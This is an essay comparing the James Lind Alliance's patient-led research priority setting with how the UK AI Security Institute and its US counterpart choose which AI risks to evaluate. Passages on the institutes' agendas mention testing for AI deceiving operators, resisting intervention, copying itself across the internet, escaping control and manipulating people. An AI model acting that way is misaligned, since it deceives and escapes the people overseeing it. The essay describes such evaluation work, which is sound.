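# Public Involvement in Setting Health Research Priorities as a Model for Choosing Which AI Risks to Evaluate

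## How research questions are chosen in medicine and at AI safety institutes

Research priority setting means deciding which questions to study when there isn't enough money or researchers to study them all. In most fields, scientists propose projects, other scientists review the proposals, and a funder chooses among them. In British health research, patients, carers and clinicians have also met since the mid-2000s to agree which unanswered questions about a condition matter most to them. They have done this chiefly through the James Lind Alliance (JLA), a non-profit initiative that runs a set method for these exercises. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the UK government's main funder of applied health research, supports the JLA.

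Governments now face a comparable choice about artificial intelligence. The UK, the US and several other countries have set up AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced AI systems. No institute can test for every harm an AI system might cause or help someone cause, so each needs an evaluation agenda, a list of the risks it will build and run tests for. In the UK, ministers, officials and technical specialists have largely drawn up that list. Lay people are those who take part as patients, users or members of the public, not as specialists in the subject. Could they help choose the risks while specialists continue to build and run the tests and interpret the results?

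The proposal would involve the public only in choosing which AI risks to evaluate, so it is narrower than a public vote on AI policy. A lay participant might argue that an institute should evaluate fraud against older people before instability in financial markets. She would have no say over how many prompts a fraud test needs, whether a particular model did badly on it, or whether a company may release that model.

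In health research, public involvement means that members of the public help make decisions about the research. It differs from research on the public, such as an opinion poll, in which people supply data and someone else decides what to do with it. It also differs from publicity aimed at the public. Lay members usually bring lived experience, which is knowledge gained from having a condition, using a service or suffering a harm.

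### The mismatch in research on knee osteoarthritis

Much of the case for involving patients in choosing research questions goes back to a small study of knee osteoarthritis. *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer* (Tallon et al., 2000) examined whether researchers were studying the treatments that people cared about. Tallon and colleagues searched for published and unpublished studies of treatments and sorted them by type, then ran focus groups and a postal survey of what they called research consumers, the people who would use the findings.

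There were 550 studies of drugs (59% of the total) and 238 of surgery (26%). Everything else made up the remaining 15% or so. Of the 67 people who answered the survey, 24 (36%) ranked knee replacement as the top priority for research and 14 (21%) ranked education and advice first.

Four months earlier, members of the same group had published a letter in the *BMJ* showing that patients relied on treatments researchers had seldom tested. Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000), in *Consumer involvement in research is essential*, found that, of 930 studies, 3.5% dealt with physiotherapy, 6.5% with educational treatments and 5.3% with complementary therapies. They also sent a questionnaire to 112 people with the condition, and 93 replied, though not everyone answered every question. Among those who did, 63% had tried physiotherapy, 53% had received some form of education about their condition and 23%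 had used complementary therapies.

Later accounts have tended to make the result sound starker than it was. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, wrote that drug trials made up the "vast majority" of the published studies, but the figure was 59%. The usual summary, that researchers wanted drugs and patients wanted something else, also leaves out surgery. Surgery was the second most studied kind of treatment, and the most popular first choice in the survey was an operation. The views of 67 people with an interest in one condition are weak evidence about medical research in general. Treatments that people commonly use do not necessarily need more study, since they may already have good evidence behind them.

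The gap on education and advice is harder to dismiss. About a fifth of respondents made it their first choice, but only 6.5% of the studies covered it. Clinicians appear to have agreed with patients. Crowe and colleagues, summarizing the study, report that rheumatologists, physiotherapists and general practitioners had as little enthusiasm for more drug trials as patients did, and that both groups wanted better evaluation of physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping with a long-term painful illness. On this evidence, patients and clinicians disagreed more with researchers than with each other.

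Part of the explanation is how funders award money. Crowe and colleagues describe a second comparison, from 2003, of randomised trials that the main non-commercial funders in the UK had supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and the medical charities mostly waited for researchers to send in proposals, and their trials concentrated on drugs, cancer and heart disease. The Department of Health and the health service's own research programme mostly decided what they needed to know and then invited bids, and their trials covered a much wider range of treatments and illnesses. The second arrangement did not require patients to help choose the questions, so the comparison is evidence that it matters who sets the question, but only indirect evidence for lay involvement.

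Tallon, Chard and Dieppe wanted patients' opinions where the research bears directly on patients and their experience of an illness. They wrote that they did not want "research by committee", and they left room for exploratory science. They also accepted that involving patients could make individual projects slower and more expensive.

### The founding of the James Lind Alliance

Two bodies are named after James Lind, an eighteenth-century Scottish naval surgeon who compared six proposed remedies for scurvy in a controlled trial and found that oranges and lemons worked far better than the rest. *Tackling treatment uncertainties together* (Chalmers, Atkinson and colleagues, 2013) traces their history back to a meeting in April 2001, where more than 40 people, including patient representatives, journalists, doctors and research funders, discussed how to spread knowledge about fair tests of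 treatments. The Medical Research Council later asked Iain Chalmers to take the subject forward. Chalmers, a co-founder of the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, announced the James Lind Initiative at the end of 2003.

Chalmers then sought help from Nick Partridge, who chaired INVOLVE, an organisation that promoted public involvement in health research, and from John Scadding, dean of the Royal Society of Medicine. Together they set up the James Lind Alliance to find research priorities that patients, carers and clinicians shared. Newcastle University dates the Alliance to 2004. The 2003 date in other sources is probably that of the Initiative, its parent organisation.

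The James Lind Alliance used the knee study as the opening example in an introduction to its work dated August 2005. It argued that industry and academics did not necessarily share the priorities of patients and clinicians, and that potentially valuable areas of research were neglected as a result. Most funders consulted professionals when choosing which areas to support, and some involved patients in designing particular projects, but the Alliance said few tried to find out which areas patients and professionals both thought needed work. It also warned against assuming that patients and clinicians would always agree, so a process was needed to find out whether they did.

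A priority setting partnership (PSP) is a single exercise in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on the most important unanswered questions about one subject and rank them in a list known as a Top 10. Importantly for any comparison with AI, even a popular question qualifies only if it is an evidence uncertainty, meaning that a check of existing research shows it to be unanswered.

According to Chalmers and colleagues, the founders did not know whether anyone would want this, so they described their idea in articles and meetings, waited for invitations, and were ready to admit failure if none came. Patients and carers showed plenty of interest, but clinicians were often hard to engage. The first partnership, on asthma, involved one patient organisation and one clinical organisation, and developed slowly. By March 2013 the Alliance had completed 13 partnerships and 12 more were under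 way. An NIHR coordinating centre took over its management the following month.

To support the partnerships, the founders built a public database of unanswered questions about treatments, which held 4,760 entries by the end of 2012. About 14% came directly from patients or carers and 5% from clinicians. Two-thirds came from clinical guidelines and systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the existing studies on a question. Researchers already had a long list of unanswered questions but lacked patients' views on which ones mattered.

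### What an AI safety institute tests

The UK government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time it hosted the international AI Safety Summit. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The institute has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025.

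An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what it does to the people who use it. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) describes one in which staff worked with other parts of government to write requests for technical help with crime, such as guidance on embezzling from a company without alerting its auditors. They reworded and repeated the requests to make a large set, put them to a variety of AI models, and had another language model sort the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. A model that often gives substantial help has weak training in refusing criminal requests.

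The institute acknowledges that this test covers only text, uses single requests with no follow-up, and measures only whether a model complies. The test does not measure whether the answer would help a criminal more than an internet search would, which the institute planned to study by comparing AI models with people using search engines.

That test involved several kinds of decision. Somebody decided that crime deserved testing, somebody picked the areas of crime, and others decided how to reword the requests and grade the answers. Health researchers are familiar with the step of turning a broad priority such as "crime" into a specific question that a test can answer, which is usually called translation. The proposal for lay involvement most directly concerns the first decision. It is less clear how far lay people could contribute to the later ones.

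Other evaluations would be much harder for an outsider to follow. By 2025 the AI Security Institute had built more than 80 automated tests of skills useful in cyber attacks and 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. It also brings in cyber experts to probe models by hand for abilities the automated cyber tests miss. In 2026 the institute reported that two recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured the gap at six to ten months.

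Findings like these go to ministers, allied governments and the companies that make the models, but the institute has no power to act on them. The government said in 2023 that the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions. Its influence comes from what it knows, so its choice of what to test matters a great deal. If it does not test for a risk, officials must learn about that risk from the companies or from researchers with less access, or wait until people come to harm.

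### The agenda of November 2023

The government expected early evaluations to cover four areas, and said that the focus would probably widen as the institute grew.

Dual-use capabilities were abilities with good uses that could also help someone do harm, for instance in cyber crime, biology, chemistry, mass disinformation or obtaining weapons. The government listed psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy and trust in institutions under societal impacts. System safety and security meant testing whether the safeguards on AI models hold up against people determined to break them. Loss of control covered the possibility that people could no longer restrain a capable system, and the plan was to measure abilities such as deceiving human operators or resisting intervention.

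The government wrote that the institute "expects to solicit input from a broad range of partners" on its first research agenda, and that it would bring together expert communities to guide the development of evaluations. The government also suggested ways to involve the wider public, without committing to them. The institute might help set up a clear way for members of the public to report harms from AI systems already in use, and it might build platforms through which people could contribute to risk assessment and model training. A reporting channel would have supplied evidence about harms people had suffered, but the institute would still have decided what to do with it.

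### The change of name in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government said in a press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The government added that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

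Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work would not change, and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which said the institute would evaluate biased outputs and systemic discrimination, among other things. Most of the original programme survived, but it no longer covered bias and discrimination, which affect many people who have no connection with national security.

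Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. He said that bias still mattered but that other parts of his department would address it, through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance, the checking of AI systems for trustworthiness. This division of labour is reasonable on paper, but it means that the body companies allow to test their models before release has been told to look at other things.

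Kyle also wrote that the change brought the government "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He may have been right, but he cited no survey or consultation that would let readers check. A minister had decided what the public wanted without any visible process for asking it. Elsewhere in the letter he reported that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they come from, which shows that ministers can direct the institute, whatever freedom it has in choosing its tests.

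### The research agenda of 2025

The institute published its own agenda after its change of name, listing six risk domains. Cyber misuse is the use of AI to support attacks on computer systems, and criminal misuse is its use in a range of other crimes. Dual-use science covers systems that are highly capable at scientific work and could help people misuse it. The autonomous systems domain covers AI that escapes control or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Societal resilience, new that year, covers risks that arise as AI spreads through the economy and public life, such as over-reliance on it or disruption to jobs. Human influence covers AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people.

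The areas of 2023 line up with these domains only roughly:

| Area in November 2023 | Nearest match in the 2025 agenda |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse |
| Societal impacts | Societal resilience, human influence |
| System safety and security | No risk domain; a team studies safeguards as part of work on solutions |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems |

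Manipulation and psychological effects were still included under "human influence." None of the six definitions mentions bias or discrimination, as the press release had indicated.

The institute describes its selection criteria in general terms. It looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and for risks that the most advanced AI capabilities make much worse. Among possible solutions, it favours those that a government research organisation is best placed to deliver. It does not weight these factors or publish a ranking, so outsiders cannot work out why it chose one risk over another. The JLA's founding values, by contrast, included openness about its methods and about participants' vested interests.

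The factors also call for different kinds of knowledge. Testing can show whether the newest models make a given crime easier. But how severe a harm is, and how to compare a rare catastrophe with a common misery, depend partly on what people value, and technical training gives no special authority on values.

The AI Security Institute says that its list may change as it gathers input on emerging risks "from across governments, society and national security", but does not explain in that passage how input from society reaches it. The partners it names include the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, law enforcement and the AI companies. When discussing future research in its agenda, the institute repeatedly says it may add topics after consulting subject matter experts and in light of government priorities. It describes its advisory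 board as consisting of national security and machine learning leaders.

The institute studies members of the public through experiments on how chatbots affect their users and surveys of attitudes to AI. In one survey of more than a thousand people, most UK respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human. The institute also planned interviews and field observations for its work on societal resilience, with attention to places where people encounter AI without being able to control it or consent to it. These studies could tell the institute much about what worries people, but health researchers would call them research on the public, because the respondents did not decide what the institute would test next.

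Secrecy would also limit public involvement. The institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, and it left the details of dual-use science out of the agenda. In 2023 the government argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the work requires access to very sensitive knowledge. A lay panel would therefore have to choose from an incomplete list unless its members had security clearance.

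The institute has since moved closer to the centre of government. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the public sector's use of AI.

### The American institute

The US government narrowed its institute's remit a few months after the UK did. The Biden administration had placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary in the Trump administration, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His department told the centre to make voluntary testing agreements with AI companies and to lead unclassified evaluations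 of capabilities that might threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main examples. The department also told it to assess AI systems from rival countries.

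## How a James Lind Alliance partnership arrives at ten questions

A priority setting partnership usually spends 12 to 18 months turning hundreds or thousands of comments from patients, carers and clinicians into a ranked list of ten questions. The James Lind Alliance (2021) describes the method in version 10 of its *Guidebook*. Partnerships can adapt many details, but they must follow rules about who may vote, what must happen before ranking begins, and what they publish at the end. According to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, more than 150 partnerships have published their priorities.

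### Setting up a partnership

In practice, a condition gets a partnership when an organisation asks for one and can find the money. Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships, including leaders based in universities, patient organisations and charities. The applicant answers a questionnaire about money, staff, the subject, patient involvement and the funders the partnership hopes to influence. A small JLA team at the University of Southampton then judges whether the applicant is ready.

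A steering group of about 12 patients, carers and clinicians runs the partnership. Members often belong to a charity or professional society, and the group usually meets monthly. It settles the scope, oversees the surveys, approves the wording of questions and takes the finished list to funders. A JLA adviser chairs the meetings. Advisers are self-employed facilitators whom the Alliance trains and supervises and the partnership pays directly. They need not know anything about the illness, since their job is to keep the group to the method and stop any one person or organisation from controlling it.

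Deciding the scope can be difficult even for experts. When a partnership on advanced heart failure started work in 2017, doctors had no agreed definition of "advanced". The European Society of Cardiology's definition relied partly on scan results, which patients seldom know. The steering group instead limited the scope to people with diagnosed heart failure who were not in hospital and whose symptoms, such as breathlessness, affected their quality of life. This let patients and carers tell whether the survey was meant for them.

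The James Lind Alliance also asks steering groups to consider whether a subject will produce questions that people can rank against each other. Most partnerships avoid the hardest comparisons by staying within one condition or one kind of care. Participants may have to choose between better pain relief and earlier diagnosis, but nobody asks them whether arthritis deserves more research than stroke. An AI safety institute that asked lay people to choose between fraud and biological weapons would give them a harder task.

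### Who may not vote

Drug companies and other businesses cannot vote on the priorities, and neither can researchers unless they are also patients, carers or practising clinicians. The James Lind Alliance reasons that these groups might appear to have a stake in the result, and that they already have other ways to influence research.

Researchers may sit on the steering group, where their experience is useful for working with funders, but the adviser has to make sure that they do not sway the outcome. A researcher may even lead a partnership, but cannot vote at any stage without a clinical role or personal experience of the condition. Clinicians who also do research can vote if they still treat patients and declare their interests. In some subjects, partnerships have needed to hear from businesses that serve patients, such as high-street pharmacists. These businesses have worked with steering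 groups but have not taken part in the ranking.

Similarly, partnerships should not take funding directly from anyone who could profit from the result. This rule alone would not exclude a charity that received money from a drug company and then paid for a partnership, but the Alliance also tells partnerships more generally to avoid commercial influence.

Clinicians keep their vote, although they too have specialties and careers to think about. The Alliance relies on declarations of interest and equal numbers of patients and clinicians to manage these interests.

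### The open survey

The first survey collects questions from patients, carers and clinicians. The James Lind Alliance advises partnerships not to ask for "research questions", because people who know little about research may feel they have nothing to offer. Instead, the survey asks patients and carers to write about what matters to them, and clinicians to recall moments with a patient when they did not know what to do. Some clinicians find such moments hard to admit, so the survey is anonymous.

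The survey usually stays open for two or three months, mostly online, with paper copies for those who want them. The steering group watches who is replying and aims its publicity at groups that are missing. The number of responses varies widely. A partnership on life after stroke heard from 106 people, who sent in 548 questions, while one on bipolar disorder heard from 3,285 people, who sent in 14,398. The Alliance sets no target and prefers a wide range of respondents to a large number, because the aim is to find themes. Large responses are also expensive to process, so some partnerships limit each person to three questions or stop sorting once no new themes appear.

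Respondents choose themselves, so they may differ from people who don't reply. There is also no response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Casper Schoemaker of the Dutch partnership on juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a form of arthritis that begins in childhood, found that people with more education were over-represented in its online surveys and that young children had hardly answered. The partnership put paper copies in outpatient clinics, which brought in many replies from people with less education. It also ran discussion groups for children aged 10 to 13, who contributed about 90 questions. Two of the children's top questions made the final Top 10.

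These remedies take money and staff time, and partnerships do not always plan for them. One partnership told the Alliance afterwards that it should have spent more time with people unlikely to answer an online questionnaire. Few partnerships have translated their surveys, and the Alliance suggests working through community organisations, places of worship or local radio instead.

### Turning comments into questions

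An information specialist sorts the replies. The specialist must be able to handle a large set of written comments, understand medical terms and judge the quality of research, but does not need to know about the particular condition. They remove blank entries and names, give each comment a reference number and group similar comments.

Many comments are not research questions. Some people want advice or information, and others raise matters outside the partnership's scope. The specialist has to check personal stories for questions that research could answer. The steering group must agree to every exclusion and decide what to do with the excluded comments. The partnership on sight loss sent some to an organisation interested in social research. The one on scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, passed questions about causes to a charity that funds such research. Requests for information can go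 to patient charities, which may use them to write answers to common questions.

The specialist then merges similar comments into summary questions in plain language. Where possible, each question names a group of patients, a treatment, something to compare it with and an outcome. Few comments contain all four, so the specialist often has to supply what is missing, which can change the meaning. In a sample of comments about mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, bereaved carers and a patient described how much it helped to have doctors, nurses or other contacts they could reach. The partnership turned these comments into a question about whether weekly telephone support during chemotherapy reduces hospital admissions, side effects and anxiety. Nobody in the sample had mentioned chemotherapy, hospital admissions or a weekly call, though other respondents may have.

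Merging can also make questions vaguer. Clinicians and patients sent the scoliosis partnership several questions about prevention, including whether wearing hip abduction shorts at night would prevent scoliosis in children with cerebral palsy. Others were about a named drug, spinal braces or the way a growing child walks. The partnership combined them into a single question about the best strategies for preventing scoliosis, which was easy to understand and vote on but too vague for a researcher to design a trial from.

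The James Lind Alliance accepts that this work is "interpretative and subjective". It expects patients, carers and clinicians on the steering group to check that the new wording is fair, and it requires partnerships to publish the original comments next to the questions, so researchers can see what people wrote. Publishing the comments is less helpful to people voting in the second survey, because they mainly rely on the summary questions. Once that survey begins, the wording is fixed, apart from small changes that everyone at the final workshop accepts.

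### Checking what research has already answered

A question can go forward only after someone has checked that it is an evidence uncertainty. Specialists have the most influence at this stage. A question qualifies if no reliable, up-to-date systematic review addresses it, or if such reviews show that the answer is still unknown. The James Lind Alliance counts a review as up to date for three years. It recommends that partnerships search at least the Cochrane reviews, the guidelines of the national bodies that advise the health services in England and Scotland, and guidance from the relevant royal colleges.

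If patients keep asking a question that research has already answered, someone has failed to tell them the answer. The dementia partnership passed its answered questions to the Alzheimer's Society's communications team, and the psoriasis partnership made videos of health professionals discussing its own.

The information specialist usually does the search, although patients on some steering groups have helped. The steering group agrees the search method with the adviser and publishes it on a standard form. The Alliance asks only that the search be proportionate and that questions be broadly unanswered. An ongoing trial does not disqualify a question, since one trial may not settle it.

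The same search also finds gaps that researchers have pointed out in their reviews. Steering groups can add these to the list, but some leave out questions that are too technical for lay voters, and some limit the number so that researchers' questions do not overwhelm those from the survey.

### The second survey

The surviving questions form a longlist, which the Alliance suggests keeping to 60 or 70 at most. Steering groups that have too many can cut questions that only one or two people raised. The stillbirth partnership gave lower priority to questions from a single person or a single kind of respondent. The dementia partnership removed questions based on one or two submissions, then asked staff on the Alzheimer's Society helpline to put back any that mattered to people who were unlikely to have answered the survey. This kind of filter favours common complaints, so a question about an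 unusual side effect that only one patient had noticed would probably be cut unless someone made a case for it.

A second survey then asks patients, carers and clinicians to choose the ten questions that matter most to them, and sometimes to rank those ten. When people rank them, a first choice gets ten points, a second choice nine, and so on down to one. The organisers total the points from clinicians separately from those from patients and carers.

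The organisers rank the questions separately for each group, using that group's totals, and score each question by its position in each list. With 38 questions, the number in the oral and dental health partnership, the top question in each list scores 38 and the bottom one scores 1. The organisers then add each question's two position scores. Each group therefore counts for half, even if 900 clinicians and 100 patients reply. If the organisers added the original totals instead, the group that sent in more replies would decide the result.

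Questions do best under this scoring when both groups rank them fairly high. A question that clinicians rank first and patients rank 20th scores 57 (38 plus 19), while one that both groups rank eighth scores 62 (31 plus 31). The James Lind Alliance reports that questions vital to one group have sometimes missed the shortlist because the other group had little interest in them. It suggests that steering groups consider another way of combining the rankings when the groups' lists are very different. The adult social work partnership, for example, shortlisted the top ten from each of its three groups.

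The shortlist usually has 20 to 30 questions. The Alliance's figures for five partnerships show how far the numbers fall:

| Partnership | People in first survey | Questions on longlist | People in second survey | Questions on shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult social work | 485 | 61 | 632 | 21 |
| Autism | 1,213 | 40 | 1,266 | 25 |
| Blood transfusion and donation | 408 | 50 | 568 | 25 |
| Palliative and end-of-life care | 1,403 | 83 | 1,331 | 28 |
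| Type 2 diabetes | 2,500+ | 114 | 1,500+ | 24 |

### Type 2 diabetes, from 8,000 questions to ten

A steering group decides a great deal for itself, as the partnership on type 2 diabetes shows. More than 2,500 people sent in over 8,000 questions, and sorting and checking reduced these to 114, far more than the Alliance recommends for a second survey. The steering group discussed at length whether to cut the list, and decided that people who had responded in such numbers would not mind a long one. More than 1,500 people then chose and ranked ten questions each.

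Patients and clinicians had very different priorities, so the steering group kept their rankings separate and built a shortlist of 23 from the questions each group ranked highest. It then looked at the ten questions that Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents had ranked highest and added the one missing from the shortlist. The final workshop reduced these 24 questions to ten.

The group had good reasons for each of these choices and explained them in a published paper. But a different committee could have cut the longlist to 70, combined the rankings as the standard method suggests, and sent different questions to the workshop. The 8,000 submissions limited which questions could reach the Top 10, but the group's choices also helped determine the final list.

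### The final workshop

Between 12 and 30 patients, carers and clinicians meet for a day to agree the Top 10. The steering group selects them for a mix of backgrounds rather than first come, first served, and decides whether its own members should take part. Everyone receives the shortlist in random order and ranks it alone before the meeting.

The workshop uses an adapted form of the nominal group technique, in which each person gives a view in turn before the group discusses and ranks the options. In the morning, participants split into three groups, each with a mix of patients, carers and clinicians, and a JLA adviser facilitates each group. Each person names the questions they think most and least important, usually three of each, and explains why. The adviser lays out the shortlisted questions on cards, and the group rearranges them until all are ranked. The backs of the cards can show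 how patients, carers and clinicians voted in the second survey, to remind the group of the views of people who are not in the room.

The organisers then add the three groups' rankings together, and the question with the lowest total comes first. A question ranked fourth, fifth and fifth has a total of 14, so it finishes ahead of one ranked first, fourth and tenth, which has a total of 15. Everyone discusses the combined list, then splits into three new groups to revise it, concentrating on the upper half. The organisers add up the rankings again. Finally, all the participants settle the Top 10 together, voting if they cannot agree.

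Clinicians are more used than most patients to speaking in meetings, so the James Lind Alliance takes several precautions at its workshops. Everyone speaks in turn before the open discussion starts, and advisers draw in quiet patients and carers. Name badges carry no titles, although participants can often identify the consultants from the short biographies they receive. Patients can ask to speak to the chair beforehand or take a break in a quiet room. Advisers also protect the clinicians, since some patients are unhappy with their treatment and the workshop is not the place to criticise the doctors who attend.

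Organisers do not always get the numbers they want. *Defining Priorities for Future Research* reports that a kidney transplant partnership planned for about 25 people in February 2016 but had 20 because of illness and work. *Research priorities for faecal incontinence in adults* reports that 13 patients and 15 health professionals attended a workshop in October 2024.

The Alliance developed an online version of its workshop during the Covid-19 pandemic. It advised partnerships to bring about 15 questions instead of 25, and it dropped the final round with the whole group because facilitators rely on body language to tell whether people really agree. An Australian partnership on inherited eye disease later spread its online workshop over two half days and paid participants with lived experience A$40 an hour, as *Australian research priorities for inherited retinal diseases* reports. Meeting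 in person was never possible for people with cystic fibrosis, who can pass dangerous infections to each other. *Adapting the James Lind Alliance priority setting process* (Rowbotham, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes changes to the method that let them take part.

### Publication and follow-up

The partnership must publish the ranking of every question from the workshop, not only the Top 10. It also publishes the longlist, examples of the original comments, the evidence it checked and the number of people who took part at each stage. Each workshop question comes with a short, plain-language explanation of why it matters.

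Advisers usually step back at this point, and the steering group looks for funders. The James Lind Alliance passes each list to the NIHR's research programmes, according to its April 2023 summary, *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership*. But the questions in a Top 10 are rarely precise enough to fund, so the steering group still has to work with researchers to turn them into studies, which can take years.

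Lists also go out of date. The cystic fibrosis partnership published its Top 10 in 2018 and was the first to revise one for a particular disease. Five years later, many patients had access to drugs that act on the faulty protein behind the condition, and *A refresh of the top 10 research priorities in cystic fibrosis* gives those drugs as one reason for the revision. The palliative care partnership has also revised its list, as Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues (2026) report in *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care*.

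### Time and cost

The usual 12 to 18 months covers only agreeing the priorities, and some partnerships take longer. The advanced heart failure partnership started in April 2017 and did not close its second survey until February 2019, although only 192 people had answered the first. The James Lind Alliance says the process is long partly because reaching patients and carers properly takes time, and partly because hardly anyone works on a partnership full time.

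The Alliance does not give a typical total cost, because it depends heavily on what the partners can provide for free, but it keeps a spreadsheet of past costs for people who ask. It estimates that an adviser needs about 10 days, an information specialist 20 to 30, and a coordinator at least one or two days a week throughout. Together, these come to roughly 80 to 200 working days over 12 to 18 months. This total excludes the time of the partnership's leader, the two extra advisers at the workshop and the steering group's monthly meetings. Other costs include travel, the venue and publicity, and patients' time if the partnership pays for it.

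The NIHR pays for the JLA's central team but does not normally fund the partnerships. Charities and professional bodies cover most of the partnerships' costs, alone or jointly, which favours conditions that already have well-organised supporters.

### How much the final order means

The James Lind Alliance acknowledges that a different group of people on a different day could choose a different Top 10. It defends the workshop on the grounds that the second survey records what people already think, while the workshop lets them hear from others and change their minds. At the Dutch arthritis workshop, for example, one question had fallen out of the Top 10 and adding up votes would not have restored it, but the participants put it back, partly because the children had ranked it highest.

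Discussion can reward people who argue well, and a workshop of 20 or 30 cannot represent every patient with a common disease. The Alliance says it cares more about balancing clinicians and patients than about how representative each participant is. Participants can also try to make room for more topics by merging questions, and steering groups have to agree in advance how much merging to allow. Whether a question finishes 10th or 11th may depend on who could attend that day. Funders would do better to treat the upper part of the list as a group of important questions than to rely on the exact order.

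Outsiders have little evidence for judging how well the process works. Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* that most publications discuss a partnership's results and give little detail about the method. They interviewed 30 people involved in a project on juvenile idiopathic arthritis to find out how the project reached its decisions. Drury, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, write that such partnerships "are considered the gold standard", but they had taken part in one themselves. A stricter test would be to give the same shortlist to two separate workshops and compare the results.

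## What the UK's health research funder requires of researchers

A Top 10 comes with no money, so patients' priorities affect research only if somebody funds the studies. In Britain, NIHR is the obvious funder to ask. NIHR also expects the researchers it funds to work with patients, which is easy to confuse with letting patients choose what it funds.

NIHR expects almost every applicant to involve patients in the study they propose. It also gives patients a say in its research agenda through a few separate channels, which applicants are free to ignore. In a study testing a physiotherapy programme for back pain, for example, patients might help choose the exercises, rewrite the information leaflet or decide which results to measure. They have a say in the agenda only if they can help decide whether NIHR should fund research on physiotherapy for back pain at all.

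### The involvement part of an application

NIHR supports biomedical research centres (BRCs) at hospitals and universities, and several of them advise applicants. According to NIHR Cambridge BRC's *Guidance for researchers for completing PPI sections for NIHR Grants*, most forms ask two main questions about patient and public involvement (PPI): what applicants have already carried out and what they plan for the rest of the project. Applicants who reach the second stage must also explain how they will manage, report and evaluate their PPI.

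Each application also has to name someone to lead the involvement work, with time and money for the job. The University of Oxford tells its researchers that this is mandatory. The lead can be one of the applicants, including a member of the public who has joined the team, or someone the project will recruit later.

The Cambridge centre says the most important thing is to describe what the team did in response to feedback. It warns against writing that patients gave "excellent feedback". In its model answer, researchers met five patients over Zoom, learned that the patients' experiences varied a lot, and took their advice to survey a wider patient group.

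Public contributors sit on most funding panels and advise on the quality of each proposal's public involvement. Oxford's list of what panels consider includes whether patients were involved from the start, whether they changed the proposal, whether the budget covers the planned activities and whether a lay person could understand the summary. Panels also ask whether patients would think the research important. This gives patients some influence over which projects are funded, but only among those that researchers have chosen to propose.

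Sources differ on whether public involvement is compulsory. A webinar notice in NHS R&D Forum's *NIHR Webinar Series* (2025) called it "a prerequisite for all research funded by NIHR". In its *Briefing Notes for Researchers* (2021), NIHR said it expected applicants who do not involve the public to have clear reasons and be able to explain them. Oxford gives similar advice, but adds that NIHR panels are very unlikely to fund a project without involvement throughout.

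### Inclusion as a condition of funding

Inclusion is a separate requirement from public involvement. It mainly concerns who takes part in a study and whether the findings will apply to the people who need them. A trial could recruit patients of every age and ethnic group without asking any of them for advice.

NIHR (2024) made inclusion a condition of funding for new domestic programme awards from 27 November 2024 and planned to extend it to global health and infrastructure awards. Applicants must show how their research addresses inequalities in health and social care and set out the cost of doing so.

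NIHR staff and advisers had explained the reasons at a webinar the month before. Hadfield-Hudson, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *Research inclusion as a condition of funding*, pointed out that participants in heart failure research were 20 years younger than heart failure patients. They also discussed pulse oximeters, which estimate how much oxygen is in the blood. Developers first tested these on groups with little racial diversity. Decades later, a 2020 study found that Black patients were almost three times as likely as white patients to have low oxygen levels that the devices missed.

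In a first-stage application, researchers must address inclusion when they describe the background, the people the study will recruit and those it will leave out. At the second stage, they must do so for the whole project and give inclusion its own budget line. They get no extra words for this, as NIHR Manchester BRC's *NIHR's Inclusive Research Plans* (2025) points out. Since 10 November 2025, they have also had to justify how their design takes account of sex and gender.

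Hadfield-Hudson and colleagues told applicants that no study could cover every group and that they could make justified compromises over cost and time. Researchers must report on inclusion during the project, and NIHR says it will hold them to account. On their slides, the presenters promised to review problems and "respond accordingly", but did not specify a penalty.

### Paying public contributors

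On 16 December 2025 NIHR raised its payment rates for public involvement by 10%. The hourly rate went from £25 to £27.50, according to NIHR Sheffield BRC's *PPIE News*. NIHR UCLH BRC's *NIHR increases payment rates for public involvement in research* reports that payments now range from £13.80 to £495 depending on the task. NIHR will review the rates every three years.

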